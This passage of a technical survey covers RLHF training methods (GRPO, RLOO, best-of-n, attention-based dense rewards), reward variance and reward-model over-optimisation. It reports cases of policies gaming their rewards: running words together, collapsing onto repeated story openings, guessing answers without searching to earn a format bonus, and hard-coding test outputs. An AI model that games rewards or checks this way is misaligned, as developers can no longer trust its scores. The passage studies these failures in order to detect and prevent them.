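Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences when the scores are close. If four responses score 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00, the first gets a leave-one-out advantage of 0.013 but a group-normalised advantage of 1.41. According to the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the first response to the last only 50.5% of the time, so the policy would make a large update for a difference that may be noise. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division, but this gives less weight to hard problems that only one response solves, which provide a valuable signal.

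When a program marks answers as right or wrong, all the responses in a group often get the same reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that their advantages are then all zero, so only the KL term changes the policy. Its training code collects responses with non-zero advantages until it has a full batch. Exact ties are rare with a reward model, so this filter would remove few of the uninformative groups.

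The methods also apply the KL penalty differently. RLOO subtracts the total deduction from the score before comparing responses, so the five-token response would enter the comparison with 1.97. GRPO leaves the score alone and adds a penalty to the loss at each token, which it estimates as

π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

This is never negative. For the second token, whose log ratio is −0.1, it gives a penalty of 0.005 before multiplying by β, whereas the formula in the reward gave a bonus. Lambert reports that many developers now turn off the KL penalty when a program checks the answers.

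DeepSeek used GRPO with a learned reward model, sampling 64 responses per question and updating the policy once per batch. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school maths and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. These gains are over the model's starting point, so they don't show that GRPO is better than PPO.

### Treating the response as one action

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that most of PPO's components are unnecessary for language models. Since only complete responses get a score, the whole response can count as a single action, as in the bandit view. They also argue that PPO was designed for policies that start out random and produce very noisy updates. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so a value model has less noise to remove, and the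 errors it introduces may outweigh the benefit.

They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with λ, and a higher λ makes the advantages depend less on the value model's predictions. PPO clipped the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing the clipping slightly improved the reward.

The table gives win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against the human summaries or preferred replies in each dataset. The first column uses Reddit summaries and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The other two use Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

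| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but little of this gap comes from treating the response as one action. Vanilla policy gradient, which is PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping, still uses a value model and treats each token as an action. REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as one action, beat it by only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. The difference between PPO and vanilla policy gradient was larger, at 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points.

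The PPO runs may also have been poorly tuned. The Llama policy trained with PPO wrote dialogue replies that averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. On Reddit summaries, Huang and colleagues' best PPO policy, a Pythia model of the same size, beat the human summaries nearly 80% of the time, although the judge was GPT-3.5. Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter policies with PPO and DPO on five datasets, and PPO was better by 0.7 points on average. On the Anthropic data the two were almost equal, whereas in the table DPO beats PPO by 10 and 30 points.

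The evidence that a response-level method is good enough is therefore stronger than the evidence that PPO is a bad choice. When a short response gets a single score at the end, RLOO is simpler than PPO, needs one fewer network and probably performs as well. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't test tasks with rewards along the way, where separate credit for each step should be more useful.

Some newer algorithms combine the two views. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) keeps GRPO's advantage estimates but computes one probability ratio for the whole response, averaged over its length. Lambert explains that a clipped token gets no gradient, which is a problem when the token is a rare but important reasoning step. CISPO solves this by limiting the weight on each token's update without removing the update.

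### Selecting the best of several responses

A developer can use the score without training the policy. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With the four responses above, that is the one that scored 2.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so their zero point and scale have no effect.

Best-of-n still changes the distribution of responses. If there are no ties, the KL divergence from the original policy is

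log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. Reaching the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their known-reward experiment would take about 8,000 responses per prompt. Selection is therefore a fairly gentle way to use a reward model, but the cost of generating extra responses recurs with every request, whereas a trained policy needs only one response.

Best-of-n is also a quick way to test a reward model, though its results only roughly predict the results of training. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the choice of reward model affected best-of-n results much more than PPO results.

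The selected responses can also serve as training examples, as in RAFT, where the policy learns to imitate the highest-scoring response in each group. With four responses per prompt, Ahmadian and colleagues measured RAFT's win rates at 73.2%, 42.1% and 63.3% on the three tasks in the table, slightly below RLOO on each. RLOO also learns from the responses that RAFT discards. When they added random noise to the scores, RAFT's reward fell much more than RLOO's, probably because noise can change which response ranks first, and RAFT learns only from that response.

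### Spreading the score over the tokens

Another way to assign credit is to give each token its own share of the score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes the shares from the attention weights in the reward model's last block. Each weight is the fraction of information the scoring position takes from one earlier position. The method averages the weights over the attention heads, rescales them to sum to 1 over the response, and multiplies them by the score. If the rescaled weights for the five tokens are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, a score of 2.0 becomes 0.2, 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2.

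Chan and colleagues offer a proof that a policy optimal for the new rewards is also optimal for the original score. The total for each response is still 2.0, so the quantity to maximise is the same. But the theorem they rely on requires each token's extra reward to depend only on the text before and just after that token. Here it depends on the final score, which later tokens also affect. The algorithm credits a token only with rewards from that token onward, so the end token would get credit for 0.2 instead of 2.0, even though the score depended on ending the response there. The updates may therefore not lead exactly to the original optimum.

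The researchers compared their method with ordinary PPO and with spreading the score evenly over the response. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task and policy | Attention weights | Score at the end | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J, 6 billion | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA, 7 billion | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

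On film reviews, spreading the score by attention weights helped while spreading it evenly hurt, so the weights seem to contain useful information. On dialogue, spreading the score evenly was enough to produce most of the gain. An automatic judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue policy's answers to the ordinary policy's 69% of the time.

Long responses made the largest difference to stability. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be 140 to 160 tokens long, some ordinary runs reached a good policy and then lost it, while all the methods with a reward at every token remained stable. They didn't tune the settings much, so a better choice of λ or learning rate might have stabilized the ordinary runs.

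Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the score. If a response with an excellent explanation and one false sentence gets a positive score, the false sentence gets a positive reward too. The method also requires the policy and the reward model to use the same tokenizer.

A reward model can instead learn token rewards from more detailed data. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 2 improve rejected responses with as few changes as possible. In their example, a response names oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, and the edit replaces iron with aluminium and corrects the sentence about it. The reward model gives every token a reward, and training applies the ranking loss to the average token rewards of the edited and original responses. Since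 most of the text is the same, the difference between the two averages comes mainly from the changed words.

Policies trained from LLaMA-7B with these token rewards won 51.6% of comparisons against an OpenAI model, with Claude as the judge. An ordinary PPO policy won 46.5%. But a policy trained on the edited data with a single score per response won 51.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the data. The remaining 0.4 points are well within the error of 1.8 points on each figure. Token rewards halved the time PPO took to reach its best result, from four hours to two. The same family of language models wrote the edits and judged the results, which may have favoured both policies trained on the edits.

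### When scores are too close together

An algorithm learns from differences between the scores of answers, however it divides each score. Suppose a policy almost always writes one of three answers to a prompt, and the reward model gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. It also gives −1 to gibberish that the policy never writes. The reward model's accuracy is perfect, but the advantages are tiny, so the policy hardly changes.

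Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, build a theory on this observation. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores over the responses the policy itself writes to a prompt. Leaving out the KL penalty, the link with learning speed follows from the policy gradient:

size of gradient ≤ √(reward variance) × √E[‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²]

If the variance is close to zero, so is the gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives are small as well, so the gradient doesn't grow quickly once training starts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

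They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model in the proof gives a high score to one good response and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, and it doesn't establish how often this happens.

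The researchers used ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 outputs, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts with responses from the policy from 0% to 100%. The remaining prompts had responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. All the scores were on the same scale, and the starting policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

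| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of RLOO through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the true reward, at −0.28 on the policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94. Training on the squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple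 of passes, training on a learned reward model could work better than training on ArmoRM itself, although the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell later.

The negative correlations depend heavily on the squeezed model, which is perfectly accurate by construction and unlike anything a developer would train. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so we can't tell from these models which of the two helped. The results do support training a reward model on comparisons that include responses from the policy it will later train. Choosing by accuracy on UltraFeedback alone would have favoured the model trained without any such responses.

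Multiplying a reward model's scores by 10 raises their variance a hundredfold, but it also magnifies the model's errors and weakens the KL penalty relative to the score. GRPO rescales each group's scores automatically, with the same risk of magnifying noise. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold in practice for GRPO as well as RLOO. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer however small the gap is, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

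Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model for raising the true reward varied with the policy. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better results from reward models of the policy's own lineage. High variance alone wasn't enough to ensure a large gain in true reward. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

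A developer can measure reward variance before training by sampling about ten responses to each of a few hundred training prompts and scoring them with the reward model. If the scores for a prompt differ by much less than the scores of a clearly good and a clearly bad answer, the policy will probably learn little from that prompt.

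## Testing the reward model and detecting over-optimisation

High reward variance helps a policy learn quickly, but the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes. The score in the training log doesn't show when true quality starts to fall, because it rises both during over-optimisation and in a successful run.

### How an accurate reward model can fail

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. It writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. Suppose this feature is 0 for the first two answers and 1 for the third (these two values are invented). The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

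A test on pairs of different answers from this model would barely reveal the reward model's error. The reward model would be 92% accurate, because nearly all the pairs consist of the first two answers, which it ranks correctly. The next table shows the best policy at two strengths of the KL penalty, calculated with the exp(r/β) formula. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

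| | Starting model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the worst answer | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true quality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

At first the policy mostly moves from the second answer to the first, and true quality improves. With stronger optimisation, the policy moves to the third answer. On pairs of answers sampled from this more optimised policy, the same reward model would be wrong almost every time.

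Real comparisons also don't determine how a reward model will score unusual responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same held-out accuracy. At the middle size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

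When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Each model also scored its own picks much higher than models from other pretraining runs did, and agreement between the models fell as a policy trained against one of them. These two results are more worrying than the disagreement alone, which could be harmless if several summaries were equally good. Larger reward models had the same problem.

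### The gold reward model experiment

Finding the point where true quality starts to fall would normally take a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a *gold* reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its score as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these labels.

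The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-n or with PPO, and tracked the gold score. It rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R is 0 at the start. α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Each method has its own α and β.

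Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, where R = α²/(4β), and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, where R = βd. The table uses invented coefficients, with β = 0.2 for both methods, α = 0.8 for best-of-n and α = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| Method | d | KL in nats | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Best of 148 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 (peak) |
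| Best of 22,000 | 3 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 (peak) |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 100 | 0.39 |

As in the real experiment, reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n and reaches a somewhat higher peak. So at a KL of 9, best-of-n can be past its peak while reinforcement learning is still improving.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

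In reinforcement learning, a larger proxy reward model lowered β and left α almost unchanged. Even a small drop in β can have a large effect. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 35 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.07.

More data also helped, though the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Four passes through the same data were no better than one, but one pass through four times as much data was much better. Proxies with the same validation loss seemed about equally robust whether size or data had lowered the loss, but the researchers call their evidence for this weak.

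A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. When a response's proxy score is one point higher, its expected true score is higher by

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

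If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to text outside the range of the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They had seen policies write very long answers for this reason in other experiments.

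The gold labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out labelling errors, such as the preference for copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation tasks.

### Later experiments

The true score also rises and then falls in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO-style methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

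Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing rule about data. They argue that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The KL budget limits the gain until it reaches log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the amount of data limits the gain, and moving further from the starting policy only risks over-optimisation. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons would justify only 0.7 nats more, and a hundredfold increase would justify 4.6 nats more.

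They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they took the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, so it is hard to confirm that √log M is the better fit. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse than either.

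In practice, more comparisons give steadily smaller returns, though this may not hold for every dataset. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt and increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A developer with one comparison for each of 50,000 prompts could see a different curve. The theory also assumes that the quality of each response is independent, which rules out learning about one response from a similar one. And the researchers reweighted or selected responses from a fixed policy, without training a new one.

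A third study complicates the finding about policy size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to choose the better of two. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings. With judges that reasoned before answering, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one. For two smaller policies, it peaked near the end of the roughly 460 steps. This doesn't strictly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured KL instead of steps, but a developer who trains a larger policy for the usual number of steps could easily go past the peak.

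### Two failures in practice

Huang and colleagues observed over-optimisation when using human comparisons and a 1-billion-parameter policy. The KL divergence reached about 50 in one run and 85 in another, so the penalty, at a strength of 0.05, subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward. The total reward was still higher than in other runs, so the reward model's scores must have risen by more than the penalty. GPT-3.5 chose the resulting summaries over the human ones less than 20% of the time.

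The summaries ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Labellers had presumably never judged text like this, so the reward model had not been trained to score it low. Earlier warning signs were that the reward model ranked most pairs differently from GPT-3.5 and that its accuracy on one batch of validation data was 50.8%, about the same as chance.

A bug caused a stranger failure for Ziegler and colleagues. While reorganising their code, they flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to get the lowest possible score. That would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. The task was to continue stories in a positive tone, and labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. As a result, the policy soon wrote only such text, even when the story's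 opening was innocent.

The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the bug only after it had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop the training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line. A developer can also catch this kind of bug before training by passing one clearly good and one clearly bad response through the full training code and checking that the good one gets the higher advantage.

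The reward model was right about what people disliked, so this was not over-optimisation. No test of the reward model alone would have found the fault, and the fluent text would have passed an automatic check for gibberish.

### Tests before training

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is the obvious first test, and a reward model that fails it isn't worth using. Among models that pass, accuracy is a poor guide to which will train a better policy. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which did about equally well on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse at general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, although its reward rose steadily. Raychev and colleagues found that an intermediate version of a judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than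 a later version with 82.3%.

Public benchmarks test a wider range of skills. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, with answers from 20 language models and some people. Its six sections cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and ties. The ties section has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and its benchmark result is better if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Training on such scores rewards a policy more for being correct than for choosing one right answer over another.

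Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 by having 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Their PPO experiments with reward models of different lineages showed that, for PPO, the benchmark was useful for little more than identifying the worst reward models. Other benchmarks had the same weakness.

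One likely reason is that PPO can move much further from the starting policy than picking the best of 16 responses does, and a benchmark with fixed answers can't include the responses the policy learns to produce at that distance.

Developers can look for such weak points by changing a response without changing its meaning. For example, they can reword a sentence, add a typo or turn a list into a paragraph, then compare the change in score with the usual gap between a preferred and a rejected response. If these edits often change which response in a pair scores higher, a policy can gain reward by rewriting its answers without improving them. Malik and colleagues cite reWordBench, a 2025 benchmark, as part of the evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle.

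Reward models should be tested separately for reliance on length, by splitting the held-out comparisons into pairs where people chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one. A model that does well on the first group and badly on the second is relying on length. This split is more informative than a correlation between length and score, which isn't a fault by itself because people often prefer the more complete answer. The same method works for headings, lists and confident wording. RM-Bench's hard pairs, on which several of the models described earlier scored below 50%, already provide a test of this kind.

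In the study of DPO-style methods, smaller models relied more on length, but adding a length correction to the objective didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The policy presumably exploited other features instead.

A best-of-n test with increasing n is the closest thing to a trial run of policy training. The developer samples several hundred responses to each of a small set of prompts, uses the reward model to pick the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and has people or an unrelated judge rate the picks. If the ratings fall while the scores rise, the reward model already fails under mild optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for best-of-n and PPO, which makes this a reasonable test. It can't rule out failures that appear only when training moves the policy further from its starting point, such as responses with no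 spaces between words.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The simplest protection during training is to keep the policy near its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the policy's KL divergence from the starting model: 6 nats in the descriptive writing task and 10 in the positive one. After each batch, their code adjusted the strength of the KL penalty by up to 2%, raising it when the KL was above the target.

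A KL penalty seems to have the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A limit can also be too strict. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of the corresponding DPO setting, from 0.1 down to 0.002. The weakest constraint gave the best policy, with a peak gold rating of 1,122 on a chess-style Elo scale, compared with 357 for the strongest. They stopped training at about 260 steps, so the weakly constrained policies might have declined later.

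The safe limit for KL depends on the reward model, the data, the method and, because KL adds up over tokens, the length of the responses. It is more reliable to save the policy regularly, have people compare the saved versions, and keep the best one than to rely on a fixed limit. Between these comparisons, a sudden jump in KL or average length is a good reason to read some samples.

An automatic judge can make some of the comparisons if its errors differ from the reward model's. Anthropic's researchers checked their reward model against a second one with the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this may understate over-optimisation. In their own tests, reward models from the same pretraining run scored each other's top-ranked responses too highly.

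Even a separate judge can give high ratings to output with a flaw that a reader would notice at once. In one of Raychev and colleagues' most successful settings, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. Counting repeated openings and phrases would have revealed this, and it takes almost no computation.

### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make each mistake harder to exploit. Suppose five models score a bad response 3.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, so the first is wrong. The mean is 0.7, the median is 0.2, and the mean minus one standard deviation is −0.5. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises disagreement, so the policy gains little from a response that only one model scores highly.

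This requires the models to have a common zero point for each prompt, which the ranking loss doesn't provide. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the loss that pushes the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

One experiment compared groups of five reward models with single models on two summarisation tasks and on helpful dialogue. The groups were more robust, especially when each member came from its own pretraining run rather than differing only in its fine-tuning seed. Most developers can't pretrain five language models for this purpose, so they would have to combine reward models built on different public models, which the experiment didn't test.

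Averaging the scores of five reward models couldn't remove errors that all five made. Policies trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and the dialogue policy overused stock answer formats.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble average out to zero, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches the best achievable value, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n for n models. Using four times as many models would halve the shortfall. If the models share a bias, adding more of them makes the policy approach the one that maximises the biased score.

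In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), language models evaluated solutions to grade-school maths problems without access to the correct answers. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother during training, but late in the run the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, just as it had with one evaluator. The policy had evidently learned to produce wrong solutions that all the evaluators scored highly. Using several reward models is thus useful for reducing random errors, but it doesn't make it safe to train for longer without checking.

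### New labels on the policy's own responses

The most direct remedy is to have labellers judge the current policy's responses and to train the next reward model on those judgements. If the policy has begun to run words together, labellers will reject summaries with this fault, and the next reward model will learn to give them low scores.

In their summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues compared two policies, each trained on 60,000 labels. People labelled new responses throughout training for one policy, while the other used only labels on the original model's responses. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy with refreshed labels 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table, which also lists 65% for news articles. The lower Reddit figure is probably safer, though it may still include some luck because each policy came from a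 single run. In the same table, a policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 on Reddit posts 60% of the time.

Refreshed labels made no difference in the two style tasks, where labellers were split almost evenly. Those tasks needed few labels and only a small change in the policy, so the first reward model was probably still accurate at the end.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a prediction for repeated rounds. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score should rise by

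βd log k

In the earlier example, at the peak distance of 4.5, two rounds would add about 0.6 to the score of 0.9, and four rounds would add about 1.2. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the answers, and a new proxy learned from the labels. The proxies became more robust and the gold score rose, but for most versions of the method the gains faded after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the proxies 70 and 160 million, so larger models may need a different number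 of rounds.

Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. A reward model trained only on polished recent answers may no longer score clumsy ones correctly, and the policy could drift back to producing them. Wolf and colleagues also found that the supervised fine-tuned model was the most dependable starting point for the policy in every round, though restarting from it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

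Continuous labelling has its own drawbacks. Ziegler and colleagues found the software complicated and hard to debug, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, they had already trained the reward model on some of that person's answers. The time pressure also made quality control harder, and they failed to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences. They recommend working in batches, which means collecting labels, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model fixed, and only then collecting more labels. The pauses between batches give the developer time to read the new responses and check the labels before training the next reward model on them.

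## Choosing between a scalar score, a written judgement and a program check

New labels keep a learned score useful for longer, but some tasks don't need a learned score. If a maths problem has a known answer, a few lines of code can compare the policy's answer with it, and a fluent wrong answer gets no reward. Where no such check exists, a written judgement is an alternative to a scalar score.

| Source of reward | What it reads | Cost per response | How it fails |
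|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | The final answer, the test results or the final state of a system | Almost nothing for comparing answers, much more for running software | Rewards anything that passes, including guesses and tricks |
| Scalar reward model | The prompt and response | One pass through the network | Rewards features that went with good answers in training, such as length |
| Outcome or process model | The prompt and response, with predictions along the way | One pass | Credits bad reasoning that reached the right answer, or needs expensive step labels |
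| Written judgement | The prompt, the response, instructions, and often a second response or a list of criteria | One pass plus hundreds of tokens of writing | Depends on the order of the responses, gives no usable verdict, or has a fixed rubric that the policy learns to exploit |

### Program checks

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, learned mathematics and programming largely from program checks. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), its developers tested the model's code with test cases from the programming site LeetCode and used maths problems with checkable solutions, so they needed no reward model for this stage. A reproduction of the project rewards the format of the response as well as the answer, presumably because the checker has to find the answer in the text.

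A program can also check the work of agents that act on a system. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives Amazon's full recipe for post-training an open model with 106 billion parameters. In one stage, the model uses tools that read and write a database to complete tasks such as creating a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. When the model finishes, a program inspects the database and returns 1 if it is in the right state and 0 otherwise.

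Program checks can be slow. After an attempt at a software task, which takes tens to hundreds of tool calls, Amazon's code starts an isolated machine and runs a test suite to score it. If the machine fails to start or the connection drops, Chang and colleagues remove the attempt before computing advantages, because a reward of 0 would penalise the policy for an infrastructure fault.

A program check covers only what it computes. It can't tell whether a condolence letter is tactful, and if it checks only the final number, a muddled solution that ends with the correct one earns the full reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even when correctness is easy to verify, the developer has to decide whether to reward style, consistency or length, and by how much.

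Policies can exploit checks as well. If the tests for a sorting function use three lists, a program that stores the three expected outputs passes without sorting. Chang and colleagues saw a policy exploit a check while training their model to answer questions by searching the web. They gave a small bonus for putting an answer in the required format, and the policy learned to earn it by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. A policy could still make two irrelevant searches and answer from memory, so they look for this in samples of its work.

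### Outcome and process models

The scalar head can also predict at every token whether the final answer will be correct. A model that does this is called an *outcome model*. Lambert traces the idea to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a 2021 OpenAI paper by Cobbe and colleagues. The paper suggested that making predictions throughout a solution encourages the network to judge the reasoning as well as the result.

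The usual head gives a number at each token, and σ turns it into a probability pₜ = σ(w·hₜ + b). With z = 1 for a correct final answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the loss over T response tokens is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ [z log pₜ + (1 − z) log(1 − pₜ)]

This doesn't need pairs of responses. A single solution with a label is enough, and a program can supply the label.

A *process model* instead learns to predict whether each step is correct. The standard reference is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues. The model's loss has the same form, but it sums over steps, each with its own label. Training code usually places the label at a separator such as a line break and ignores all other tokens. Many versions classify steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, so the head has three outputs.

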